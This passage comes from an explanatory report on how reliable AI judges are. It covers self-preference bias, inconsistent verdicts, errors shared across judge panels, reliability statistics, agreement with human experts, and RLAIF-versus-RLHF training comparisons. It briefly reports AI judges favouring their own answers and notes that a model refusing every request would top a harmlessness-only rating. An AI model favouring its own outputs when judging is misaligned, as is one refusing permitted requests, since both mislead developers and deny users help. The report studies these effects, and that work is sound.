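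That average covers very different results. On factual multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B had a 62% probability of choosing its own wrong answer, 19 points higher than for another model's wrong answer. When Roytburg and colleagues reran Panickssery and colleagues' summarization experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points *less* likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. A difference that large in the opposite direction suggests that the other models' summaries differed from the judges' own in more than authorship, so the control is imperfect. Also, GPT-5, not people, decided which summaries were inferior. Overall, the evidence suggests that earlier studies greatly overstated self-preference, but that some large models do have it.

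The usual test is to repeat the evaluation with judges from other model families. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. All three judges produced the same order, but their win rates differed. Mistral Large gave its own responses a win rate of 45.5%, whereas GPT-4 Turbo gave them 32.7%. Mistral Large also scored the other three models, excluding the baseline, about seven points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did. That leaves roughly six points of apparent bias towards its own responses, which did not change this ranking but could change a closer one.

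An AI judge from another company isn't necessarily independent. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for judging, but warns that bias may persist because different companies' models learn from overlapping text.

### Verdicts that change from run to run

Many AI judges generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier gave three open models the same items and instructions three times. On MT-Bench, the test–retest alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. Norman and colleagues measured values of about 0.99 for some models in 2026, so not every judge is this inconsistent.

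Repeated runs also help separate random errors from systematic ones, because a majority vote cancels some of the random errors. The table shows balanced accuracy on SummaC, a benchmark for judging whether a summary is consistent with its source.

| | One run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

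Voting across runs helped by one to three points, so most of the disagreement with the human labels probably wasn't run-to-run noise. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off random sampling hurts performance, but the losses compared with a single sampled run are all under one point and no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Turning it off also removes the small benefit of voting.

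Zhu recommends testing several paraphrases of the instructions on the same responses to see whether the verdict depends on the wording. Rerunning the same prompt can't show this. The test matters even for a judge that gives the same verdict on every rerun, because a developer normally picks one wording and keeps it.

### When several judges agree

Trusting several judges when they agree protects against one judge's bias only if the others don't share it. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they all agree on 52% of pairs and are right on 98% of those. If they all make the same errors, they agree on every pair but are right on only 80%.

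Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether AI judges share errors in this way. Their clearest evidence comes from 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each answer on three rubrics. These were task quality, which covered requirements that a rater could verify, and linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, which the researchers treated as subjective. The table gives the average correlation between scores.

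| | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |

The judges' correlation with humans was 88% of the human–human correlation on task quality, but only 58% and 66% on the other two rubrics, even though the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did.

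If judges and people all responded to the same underlying quality and made independent errors, the middle figure would be the square root of the product of the outer two, or about 0.50 for task quality and 0.36 for each of the others. All three observed values are lower, so the judges must have something in common that people don't share, or people must have something in common that the judges don't. The shortfall is smallest on task quality.

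The geometry in the title is another way to express these correlations. A judge's scores form a list of numbers, which defines a direction in a space with one dimension per answer. If we subtract each list's average from its scores, the cosine of the angle between two lists equals their correlation, ignoring its sign. Lists that rise and fall together are 0° apart, and unrelated lists are 90° apart. To make the comparison fair, the researchers held out one person at a time and measured the angle from that person's scores, and from each judge's, to the average of the other two people's scores.

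On task quality, the average judge was 60.7° from the human reference and the held-out person was 56.4° from it. Averaging two judges' scores reduced the angle to 55.5°, slightly better than one person. On linguistic acceptability, one judge was 75.4° from the reference and five judges together were 67.6° from it. The researchers estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would still be 66.5° away, compared with 64.4° for one person. For hallucinations, the estimated limit was 64.6°, and one person was at 63.8°.

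Mukherjee and colleagues emphasize that no panel reaches the human level on these two rubrics, but the remaining gaps are small and depend on extrapolating from five judges. A panel of five was much better than one judge, so a panel is worth using if it is affordable. However, averaging only removes errors that differ between judges. Even a very large panel would therefore be no better than one person here, and agreement among its judges can't reveal the errors they share.

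Only one rubric was verifiable, so the contrast between verifiable and subjective rubrics is also less certain than the individual correlations. The size of the effect also varied by language. The judges' correlation with each other exceeded their correlation with people by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu.

### What classical test theory can and cannot measure

Some developers try to assess a judge without any human labels, using statistics that psychologists designed for exams. Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as

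reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Reliability depends on the responses as well as the judge. If the error variance is 1, reliability is 0.5 when the true scores have a variance of 1, and 0.8 when they have a variance of 4. The same judge therefore looks more reliable on a set that mixes excellent and terrible responses than on a set of responses of similar quality.

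KR-20 is a common estimate of reliability for checklists with yes-or-no verdicts. For K criteria it is

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / s²)

where p is the share of responses that meet a given criterion and s² is the variance of the total scores. It is high when responses that meet one criterion tend to meet the others. Zhu computed it on the science answers, for which the correct verdicts were known because Zhu had built the answers from a chosen set of points. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A developer who took 0.52 as a sign of a poor judge would have had to say the same of a perfect one. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing only how much the responses varied in quality moved the average KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

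Systematic errors can even raise KR-20. If a judge is too lenient on every criterion for certain responses, their total scores rise, and KR-20 counts the increase as a real difference in quality.

Two other statistics seem closer to what a developer wants, because they concern pass-or-fail decisions. At pass marks from four to seven points out of ten, the judge's decisions were correct 90–96% of the time. The dependability index, which compares squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.52–0.74. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates how often a decision would match the one based on a much larger pool of possible criteria, was 0.75–0.88. Neither statistic reached 1 even when calculated from the correct verdicts.

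KR-20 shows whether the checklist's criteria rank responses consistently, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether a response's pass depends on which criteria the developer happened to include. Measuring the judge's accuracy requires reference labels. Zhu suggests computing each coefficient from both the reference labels and the judge's labels, then reporting the two values together with the rates at which the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects each criterion.

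The study used one judge and artificial answers, and excluded 30 of the 210 responses because the judge's output was unusable. Counting every missing verdict as an error would raise the error rate from 4.7% to 18.3%. The argument about KR-20 doesn't depend on that rate, since the formula has no term for the judge's errors.

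## What independent studies of AI judges have found in different fields

Agreement between AI judges and people has differed widely between tasks since researchers first measured it, so a developer who reads that AI judges agree with medical experts 83% of the time can't assume a similar rate on legal advice or customer complaints. Three experiments from 2022 and 2023 found that people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. The 22% matches the result for Lee and colleagues' summarization judge. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the differences between tasks remain.

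Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, testing 11 models on 20 language datasets that already had human annotations. They call this collection JUDGE-BENCH (not the JudgeBench that Norman and colleagues used). The models were reliable judges on some tasks, but reliability varied substantially with the property being judged, the expertise of the human raters, and whether a person or a model had written the text. In training, a judge scores text written by a model, so good results on human-written text are not enough to show that it will be reliable there.

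Agreement also varies within a single field. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Thirteen of them reported percent agreement with experts, which ran from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%. Ten reported Cohen's kappa, which ran from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78. (The review's discussion gives the top of the kappa range as 0.93, but this seems to be a slip, since no result it lists is above 0.88.)

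### Four studies of single tasks

In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) used a Claude model to turn over 13,000 workplace survey comments into 70 summaries. Each summary had three themes, each with a name, a description and a quotation from the survey. Human evaluators and five AI judges rated, on a scale from 1 to 3, how well these parts matched.

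In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 assessed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students compared its reasoning with the Court's. They marked whether each of four steps in the legal test was present, then rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensive each step was and how concise the whole assessment was. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out the same evaluation.

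In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis. They rewrote published case descriptions as 16 user messages and collected 64 responses from four models. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write seven yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it validated the user's delusion. Two people without clinical training answered the questions, with a kappa of 0.80, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers then compared three AI judges with the resulting labels.

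*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when a user disputes their answer. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each reply for whether the model kept its claim, whose authority it relied on, how it treated the user, what support it gave and whether it apologized. One expert labelled 320 of the replies, and a second labelled 100 of those.

| Task | Human reference | Measure | Result |
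|---|---|---|---|
| 20 language tasks (Bavaresco and colleagues) | Existing annotations | Comparison across datasets | Reliable on some tasks, with substantial variation |
| Health care (*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*) | Experts | Percent agreement, 13 studies | 66–96% |
| Health care | Experts | Kappa, 10 studies | 0.59–0.88 |
| Survey themes (Bedemariam and colleagues) | Human evaluators | Percent agreement | 76–79% |
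| Survey themes | Human evaluators | Kappa | 0.34–0.44 |
| Human-rights cases, step present (Raina and colleagues) | Three law students | Percent agreement | 96–98% |
| Human-rights cases, comprehensiveness | Average of three law students | Spearman's correlation | 0.16–0.33 |
| Psychosis, all criteria together (Reese and colleagues) | Label agreed by two raters | Kappa, single judges | 0.56–0.75 |
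| Psychosis, by criterion | Label agreed by two raters | Kappa, majority of three judges | 0.34–0.97 |
| Disputed answers (Alnasser and colleagues) | One expert | Kappa, by type of label | 0.52–0.94 |

Readers can't use the last column to rank these tasks by difficulty, because percent agreement, kappa and correlation measure different things. Even two kappas may not be comparable. The survey study's kappas are for a three-point scale, the psychosis study's are for yes-or-no questions, and the healthcare range combines studies with different numbers of labels.

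The agreement rate depends just as much on which human reference is used. In one study from the healthcare review, an AI judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. When experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer agrees with at least one of them, so the 83% partly measures how often the experts disagreed.

Comparing criteria within a single study is safer, because the judge, the raters and the responses stay the same. The psychosis study and the study of disputed answers both allow this.

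### Clear and unclear criteria

The best-supported explanation for the spread is that some criteria leave less room for interpretation. In the psychosis study, agreement was highest on whether the response failed to suggest professional help, with a kappa of 0.97 for the majority vote of the three judges and 1.00 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Agreement was lowest, at 0.34, on whether the response encouraged or embellished the delusion. A rater can point to a sentence that recommends a doctor, but has to decide how much elaboration counts as embellishment. With only 64 responses per criterion, the 0.34 has a margin of error of at least 0.2, but the gap between the two criteria is three times as large.

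Alnasser and colleagues found the same pattern, and their second expert makes it possible to check whether people also struggled with the harder labels.

| Type of label | Judge and expert (320 replies) | Two experts (100 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit apology | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Whose authority | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Treatment of the user | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Type of support | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| What happened to the claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |

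Everyone could recognize an apology. Judge and experts alike had trouble deciding whether a model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim.

Researchers often describe this contrast as one between objective and subjective criteria. Mukherjee and colleagues' results on Indian languages fit that description, but the healthcare review fits it less well. As expected, agreement was higher when a judge checked 13,290 separate statements in hospital narratives (89%) than for mental-health counselling (73%). However, agreement was lowest (66%) for linking biomedical terms, a technical task in which GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a match was correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. Kappa was highest (0.88) for the quality of medical images, which sounds subjective. An objective criterion can still require fine distinctions, so objectivity is a poor predictor of whether a judge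 will agree with people.

### The wording of the rubric

To test whether fine distinctions caused disagreement, Alnasser and colleagues merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced". The judge's kappa with the expert rose from 0.52 to 0.67, and the kappa between the two experts also rose to 0.67.

Because the judge and the experts had similar kappas on the original four labels, the researchers attribute much of the difficulty to the labels themselves. Another result suggests that the judge also contributed to it. The two experts chose the same label for 69 of the 100 replies they shared, and the judge matched them on only 31 of those (44.9%). With the merged labels, it matched 85.2% of the replies on which the experts agreed. The judge could therefore usually tell whether a model had kept or dropped its claim, but it differed from the experts on what counted as maintaining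 a claim and what counted as modifying it. A developer who needs that distinction could try a clearer definition or a few labelled examples before giving up on it.

The other evidence on wording is weaker. Reese and colleagues tried their criteria on three spare messages and rewrote the definitions that raters disagreed on, which probably raised agreement. They suggest that an earlier mental-health study found very little agreement because it used a 10-point scale and broad criteria, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. The healthcare review also mentions a medical-education judge that graded leniently until it was given explicit instructions to be stricter. Changing the instructions can change a judge's scores, but none of these studies shows how much of the variation between fields is due to wording.

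### When almost every label is the same

Bedemariam and colleagues' figures show how an uneven mix of labels can make a judge look good. Claude 2.1 agreed with people on 79% of ratings but had a kappa of 0.41, which implies that they would have agreed on 64% by chance. On a three-point scale, chance agreement is that high only if one rating is very common. The judges also sometimes missed errors that a developer would want them to catch, rating a theme "completely aligned" when people had noticed a quotation that didn't fit or a description that left something out.

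In a more extreme example from the human-rights study, the students marked about 98% of the steps as present. The judges matched 96–98% of the students' labels for whether a step was present, but a judge that always answered "present" would have done about as well. The students agreed with each other 97% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14.

The students' inconsistent labels also complicate that study's main conclusion. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people, because the judges share a pattern that people don't. But the students barely agreed with each other on comprehensiveness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09, compared with 0.41 among the judges. Each judge's correlation with the students' average score was only 0.16 to 0.33.

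The students' alpha was low even though their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Raina and colleagues attribute the low value to the narrow range of the ratings, nearly all of which were at the top of the scale. This narrow range also makes it hard for any judge's ratings to correlate with the students', because the small differences between the students' ratings are mostly noise.

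If the judges and the students differed only in their random errors, alphas of 0.41 for the judges and 0.09 for the students would, by a rough calculation, give a correlation of about 0.31 between one judge and the average of three students. The three observed correlations average 0.24. The shortfall may reflect a bias that the judges share, but it is small for a study of 22 cases, and noise in the human ratings could explain most of the weakness in the correlations.

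The judges were also no more consistent than the students on conciseness, with an alpha of 0.08 against the students' 0.11. The judges and the students did agree on which of three prompts made GPT-5.4 reason best, but three prompts can be ranked in only six ways, so they could have agreed by chance. A judge that scores single responses poorly may still be good enough to compare averages, but a study with more systems would have to confirm that here.

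### Expert and lay raters

Bavaresco and colleagues found that the human raters' expertise affected how well the models did as judges. This is plausible, since the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the factual errors the researchers found. The other studies can't measure this effect because none of them had experts and lay people label the same responses.

Comparing studies doesn't solve this. Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa of 0.75 with untrained raters in the psychosis study is close to the median of 0.78 with experts in the healthcare review, but the tasks, scales and judges all differ. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that clinically trained raters might have produced more valid labels. Their kappa shows that the judge applied the written criteria much as two careful people did. It doesn't show whether a psychiatrist would agree with those labels, which matters more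 for "embellishes a delusion" than for "recommends professional help". A developer could find out by having clinicians label the same 64 responses.

### Newer judges

Newer models should be better judges, at least where judging requires knowledge or reasoning, but these studies offer little evidence either way because they seldom test older and newer models on the same items.

The survey study is an exception because its older model did at least as well as the newer one. Claude 2.1 agreed with people on 79% of ratings, compared with 76% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bedemariam and colleagues report a higher kappa for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.44, compared with 0.41 for Claude 2.1), but the 0.44 may be a mistake. For two raters with complete labels, the version of Krippendorff's alpha for unordered categories can't be noticeably higher than Cohen's kappa, but the paper gives Amazon's Titan Express an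 alpha of 0.41 and a kappa of 0.35. Swapping the kappas of Titan Express and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would resolve the conflict, and would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind Claude 2.1 on kappa too. Both Claude models are now obsolete, and 70 summaries are too few to separate judges this close, so the result doesn't justify preferring older judges, though it is a reason to test a new one before switching to it.

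The choice of judge can affect agreement considerably. In the psychosis study, overall kappa was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2. A majority vote of all three had a kappa of 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. The 0.19 gap between the best and worst judge was much smaller than the 0.63 gap between the easiest and hardest criterion. Judge rankings were also unstable in Norman and colleagues' study, so the best judge for one task may not be the best for another.

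A published figure is therefore most informative when it comes from a similar criterion, with the same answer options and a similar mix of labels. The name of the field is a weaker guide. A judge that reliably detects missing referrals in conversations about psychosis will probably also detect them in conversations about debt, but it may not detect when a response embellishes a delusion. Even a close match is only a reason to shortlist a judge. Calderon and colleagues' test needs so few items that checking the judge on the new task takes little effort compared with training a model on bad labels.

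### Which results get published, and by whom

The healthcare review probably makes judges look better than they are. Researchers who find that a judge disagrees with doctors can rewrite its instructions, try another model or abandon the project, and the failed version may never be published. The review could only include published results. At most 36 of its 134 studies contributed to the ranges for percent agreement, kappa and correlation. Some of the others used different measures, such as accuracy, so their absence doesn't necessarily mean that poor results were withheld, but the medians still describe a minority of the studies.

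The ranges also leave out some bad results that the review mentions, and these are a better guide to how badly a judge might do than the bottom of the ranges. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts, which is well below the stated range of 0.59 to 0.88. The judge that matched the majority of experts on 51% of items is also below the stated minimum of 66% for percent agreement. The highest correlation, 0.94, is for only one of five dimensions in a rubric.

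The medians also mostly reflect older models. GPT-4o was the most common judge, used in 34 of the 134 studies, and OpenAI models appeared in 90. Current models might do better, but the 0.24 figure came from a 2026 model.

Most of this evidence comes from researchers who don't work for the companies that made the judges. The human-rights study is from the University of Copenhagen, and the study of disputed answers is from the University of Edinburgh and Middle East Technical University. The psychosis study is from universities and small research organizations, and the healthcare review is from American universities. Bavaresco and colleagues are academics, although one is also affiliated with Unbabel, a translation company.

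The survey study is the exception, because all its authors work at Amazon, which made two of the five judges, Titan Express and Nova Pro. The results don't favour Amazon, since Nova Pro had the lowest kappa with people (0.34). The paper describes the judges as comparable to human raters, but it can't support that comparison because it doesn't report how often two human raters agreed.

Researchers who are independent of a judge's maker can still have an incentive to find that the judge works. Alnasser and colleagues needed Llama to label 32,340 replies, far too many to label by hand, so they would have lost most of their study if the validation had failed. They still published the 44.9% figure and warned readers to treat the finer categories with more caution.

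## Comparing models trained on AI labels and on human labels

A developer who plans to train on a judge's labels can test those labels by training one model on them and another on human labels, then asking people which model they prefer. This costs far more than checking agreement on 100 items, but it measures what the developer cares about. The result is informative only if the two models differ in nothing but the source of their labels.

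### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both models should train on the same prompts and the same pairs of candidate responses. Otherwise the model trained on AI labels might perform better because its prompts were more varied. Both should also start from the same SFT model, use the same training method and be tuned with equal effort. If a developer tries ten settings for one model and two for the other, the first will probably have an advantage that doesn't come from its labels.

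To measure how useful one label is, a comparison should give each model the same number of labels. A developer with a fixed budget may instead want to spend the same amount on labels for each model. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, using GPT-4's 2023 prices and running every pair in both orders, and that a human label cost $0.67. The same money therefore bought about 11 AI labels for each human one, so AI labels could have been the better purchase even if each improved the model less.

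Response length is harder to control because RLHF and RLAIF both tend to make responses longer. People may prefer the longer responses partly for their length, so the comparison needs win rates with and without a correction for it.

Human raters should do the final comparison without knowing which model wrote which response. An AI judge could favour the model trained on AI labels, especially if the judge supplied those labels. The raters should also compare both models with the SFT model. If neither has improved on it, the two will probably tie, and the tie is no evidence that the labels are equally good. For example, Lee and colleagues found that neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully improved on the SFT model on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, once they corrected for length.

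### Google's comparison of RLAIF with RLHF

Lee and colleagues, who work at Google, released their comparison in 2023 and published the final version in 2024. The models are long out of date, but Liu, Shi and Sun still cite the work in their 2026 survey when they report that RLAIF can match RLHF on summarization and dialogue. It covered three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. People had already labelled about 92,000 pairs of summaries and over 40,000 pairs of replies for each kind of dialogue. The experiment then went as follows:

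1. PaLM 2 L, a large model, labelled the same pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities.
2. They trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on the human labels.
3. They made two copies of the SFT model, which was a much smaller PaLM 2 XS, and trained each with reinforcement learning against one of the reward models.
4. From each training run they picked four versions with high rewards. They chose among these by having a language model compare their outputs with the SFT model's and by reading about a dozen examples themselves.
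5. People ranked the models' responses to new prompts, with no ties allowed. Across all the experiments there were about 2,000 sets of responses, and three people rated each set.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the first model named, before and after a correction for length.

| | Summaries | Summaries, corrected | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
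| RLAIF over SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The average summary was 164 characters long for RLAIF, 161 for RLHF and 132 for the SFT model. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts which summary people choose from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. The correction removes more than half of RLAIF's and RLHF's leads over the SFT model, although some of the extra length may have held useful information. It also moves the head-to-head result between RLAIF and RLHF from 50% to 47%, a surprisingly large change for two models whose average lengths differ by 2%. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect, and the corrected figures are probably accurate only to within a few percentage points.

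For the harmlessness task, people marked each reply as harmless or harmful rather than ranking the replies, because many were equally safe. They rated 88% of RLAIF's replies as harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the SFT model. RLAIF's 12-point lead over RLHF is statistically significant. Correcting for length changed the three figures to 91%, 78% and 64%. People rated only harmlessness on this task, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%.

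RLAIF may have led because the human labels were poor. If many pairs of replies were equally safe, the original human labellers had to choose a winner almost arbitrarily. The AI judge could give such pairs a probability near 0.5, which doesn't push the reward model towards either reply. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

RLAIF and RLHF also differed in two ways besides the source of their labels. The AI labels were probabilities, while the human labels were plain choices. This may have helped RLAIF, though graded labels are a real advantage of using a model as the judge. In summarization, the reward model for AI labels started from the SFT model, and the one for human labels started from the original PaLM 2 XS. Each starting point was better for its own labels by about a percentage point of accuracy, so this difference probably mattered little. A language model also helped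 choose the final version of both policies, so the RLHF policy received a little AI feedback too, which could have made the two policies more alike.

Models with equal win rates can also have different faults. Lee and colleagues noticed that the RLHF model's summaries sometimes included plausible details that weren't in the post, such as an age, while the RLAIF model's summaries sometimes contained run-on sentences. Raters scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the two models' scores did not differ significantly, but a sample that small could detect only a large difference.

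### Why "not significantly different" doesn't mean "equal"

Lee and colleagues report that the difference between 71% and 73% is not statistically significant, which means that chance alone could easily have produced a gap of that size between two equally good models. This doesn't show that the models are equally good, because a test with only ten comparisons would find no significant difference between almost any two models.

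The number of comparisons needed to detect a real difference between two win rates, p₁ and p₂, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for each model. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 71% and 73%, n is about 7,900 independent comparisons per model.

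The experiment was much smaller than that. Lee and colleagues don't state the sample size for each result, but they give a p-value of 0.07 for another comparison, 68% against 71%, which implies about 1,500 judgements per model. With that many judgements, a test would detect a true difference between 71% and 73% less than a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval would run from RLAIF being about five points worse to about one point better. Three people rated each set of responses, so the judgements aren't fully independent and the real interval could be wider.

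RLAIF's win rate also varied between experiments by twice the gap between RLAIF and RLHF. In a separate test, a policy trained on labels from the same judge with the same instructions beat the SFT model 67% of the time instead of 71%. The difference could come from the prompts, the raters or the training run.

Comparing the RLHF and RLAIF models directly is more efficient than comparing each with a third model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 73% for RLHF and 71% for RLAIF over the same opponent imply that RLHF would beat RLAIF about 52.5% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 3,100 comparisons in total if the two are compared directly, and about 15,800 if each is compared with the third model.

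To claim that two models are equal for practical purposes, a developer needs an equivalence test. The developer first decides how large a difference would matter, for example any win rate outside 45–55%, then collects comparisons and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the win rate. If the whole interval falls inside the range, the developer can reject both that one model is meaningfully better and that it is meaningfully worse, each at the 5% level. If the models really are equal, an 80% chance of passing requires about 860 comparisons for a margin of five points either side of 50%, 2,400 for three points and 21,000 for one point.

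If the head-to-head test of summaries also had about 1,500 judgements from 500 sets of responses, its result of 50% would pass with a margin of five points, even if the three raters always agreed. It might not pass with a margin of three points. It is therefore reasonable to say that raters liked RLAIF's and RLHF's summaries about equally, a stronger claim than the non-significant difference between 71% and 73% can support. The calculation accounts only for chance variation in the ratings. Lee and colleagues report one policy for each kind of feedback, so it is unclear how much the result would change if they repeated the training.

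### Would imitating the judge work as well?

A tie between RLAIF and RLHF also does not show whether the trained model needed preference labels. A strong model that can judge answers can usually write them too, so a developer could fine-tune on the strong model's answers instead.

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared using a strong model to write answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with using it to label preferences. They had noticed that popular public recipes used answers from GPT-3.5 for SFT but preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. A gain after the preference step might therefore reflect only the switch to a stronger model.

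They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a dataset with answers from GPT-3.5, and trained base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek, with four recipes:

| Recipe | Answers for SFT | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-3.5, all prompts | None |
| B | GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, other 90% |
| C | GPT-4, all prompts | None |
| D | GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, other 90% |

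Recipes B and D used direct preference optimization and needed only 10% of the prompts for SFT, because more prompts brought little improvement. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model.

Recipe B beat recipe A by more than ten points for most base models, the sort of gain that developers credit to AI feedback. But recipe C, which used no feedback, matched or beat recipe B for every base model, and recipe D added little or nothing to recipe C. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the feedback step produced gains almost entirely because the model that wrote the SFT answers was weaker than the model that acted as judge.

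They also checked whether the conclusion depended on direct preference optimization by training a separate reward model and using reinforcement learning with Mistral 7B. The reward model matched 84% of GPT-4's labels on pairs it had not been trained on, but the policy gained at most 3.4 points over SFT, compared with 14.4 for direct preference optimization and about 20 for SFT on GPT-4's answers. The researchers suspect that a limited computing budget held back the reinforcement learning, so the small gain is weak evidence about the method. It does show that an accurate reward model is not enough to produce a much better policy.

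#### Why imitation can win

Part of the explanation is that preference training starts from what the model already writes. With a reward r and a penalty of strength β for drifting from the SFT model, the ideal result of training is a policy that gives each response y a probability proportional to

π_SFT(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Training therefore makes responses more or less likely according to their rewards, starting from their probabilities under the SFT model. With β at 0.1, a reward that is 0.3 higher makes a response about 20 times more likely relative to the alternative. Suppose the SFT model writes an excellent answer once in 100,000 attempts and a mediocre one, with a reward 0.3 lower, in nearly all the others. Training then raises the excellent answer's frequency to only about 20 in 100,000. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can directly teach the model to write the excellent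 answer.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation with 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The strong model's answers centred on the 80th percentile and the weak model's on the 40th. They fine-tuned one policy on 500,000 of the strong model's answers and trained another on preferences between 500,000 pairs of the weak model's answers. The policy that imitated the strong model was better, even though the preference labels came from the true ranking and so had no bias. A judge that agreed better with people would not have helped here, because the weak model almost never produced an excellent answer for the judge to prefer.

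In the main experiment, however, unlike in the simulation, each pair contained one answer from the model that supplied the SFT answers and one from the model in training, because this worked better than two answers from the model in training. Recipe D's pairs therefore included GPT-4's answers, so a lack of good candidates can't fully explain why the feedback added so little.

In another test, Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of two base models. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with its own data and 68.5% with Llama 7B's, while Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's. The base model affected the win rate far more than whose answers GPT-4 had judged. Mistral's better candidate answers raised Llama's win rate by just 2.6 points, which also suggests that the simulation is only part of the explanation.

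#### How far the result goes

GPT-4 provided the labels and did the final evaluation, using the same instructions for both. This should have favoured the recipes with preference labels, since they trained the model towards GPT-4's preferences, so the success of plain SFT is more impressive than it first looks. But GPT-4 may also favour answers that resemble its own, which recipe C taught the models to write. The win rates aren't corrected for length either. It isn't clear which recipes these biases favour overall, and only human raters could settle it. The tuning was also unequal, with three learning rates tried for SFT and one for direct preference optimization.

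The study used no human labels, so it can't show whether AI labels are better or worse than human ones. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their conclusion to RLHF. People often find a detailed answer tiring to write but easy to recognize, so human preferences can teach a model more than human-written examples do. A language model, by contrast, writes a long answer as easily as a short one.

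Their criticism applies to part of Lee and colleagues' result. The SFT summarizer learned from summaries by Reddit users, which weren't very good. People preferred RLAIF's summaries to them 79% of the time and RLHF's 80% of the time. Fine-tuning on summaries written by PaLM 2 L might have achieved much of the 71% win rate without preference labels. But the criticism doesn't undermine the comparison between RLAIF and RLHF, because both started from the same SFT model.

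Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that "almost entirely" is too strong as a general rule. For helpful replies, they had the SFT model score its own outputs during training, with no separate reward model. People preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 66% of the time. The gain can't have come from a stronger model, because none was used. Longer replies may explain some of it, since Lee and colleagues give no figure corrected for length in this test. Still, a developer who reports a gain from a strong judge's labels should also show how a model performs after SFT on the same judge's answers.

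### A very small labeller

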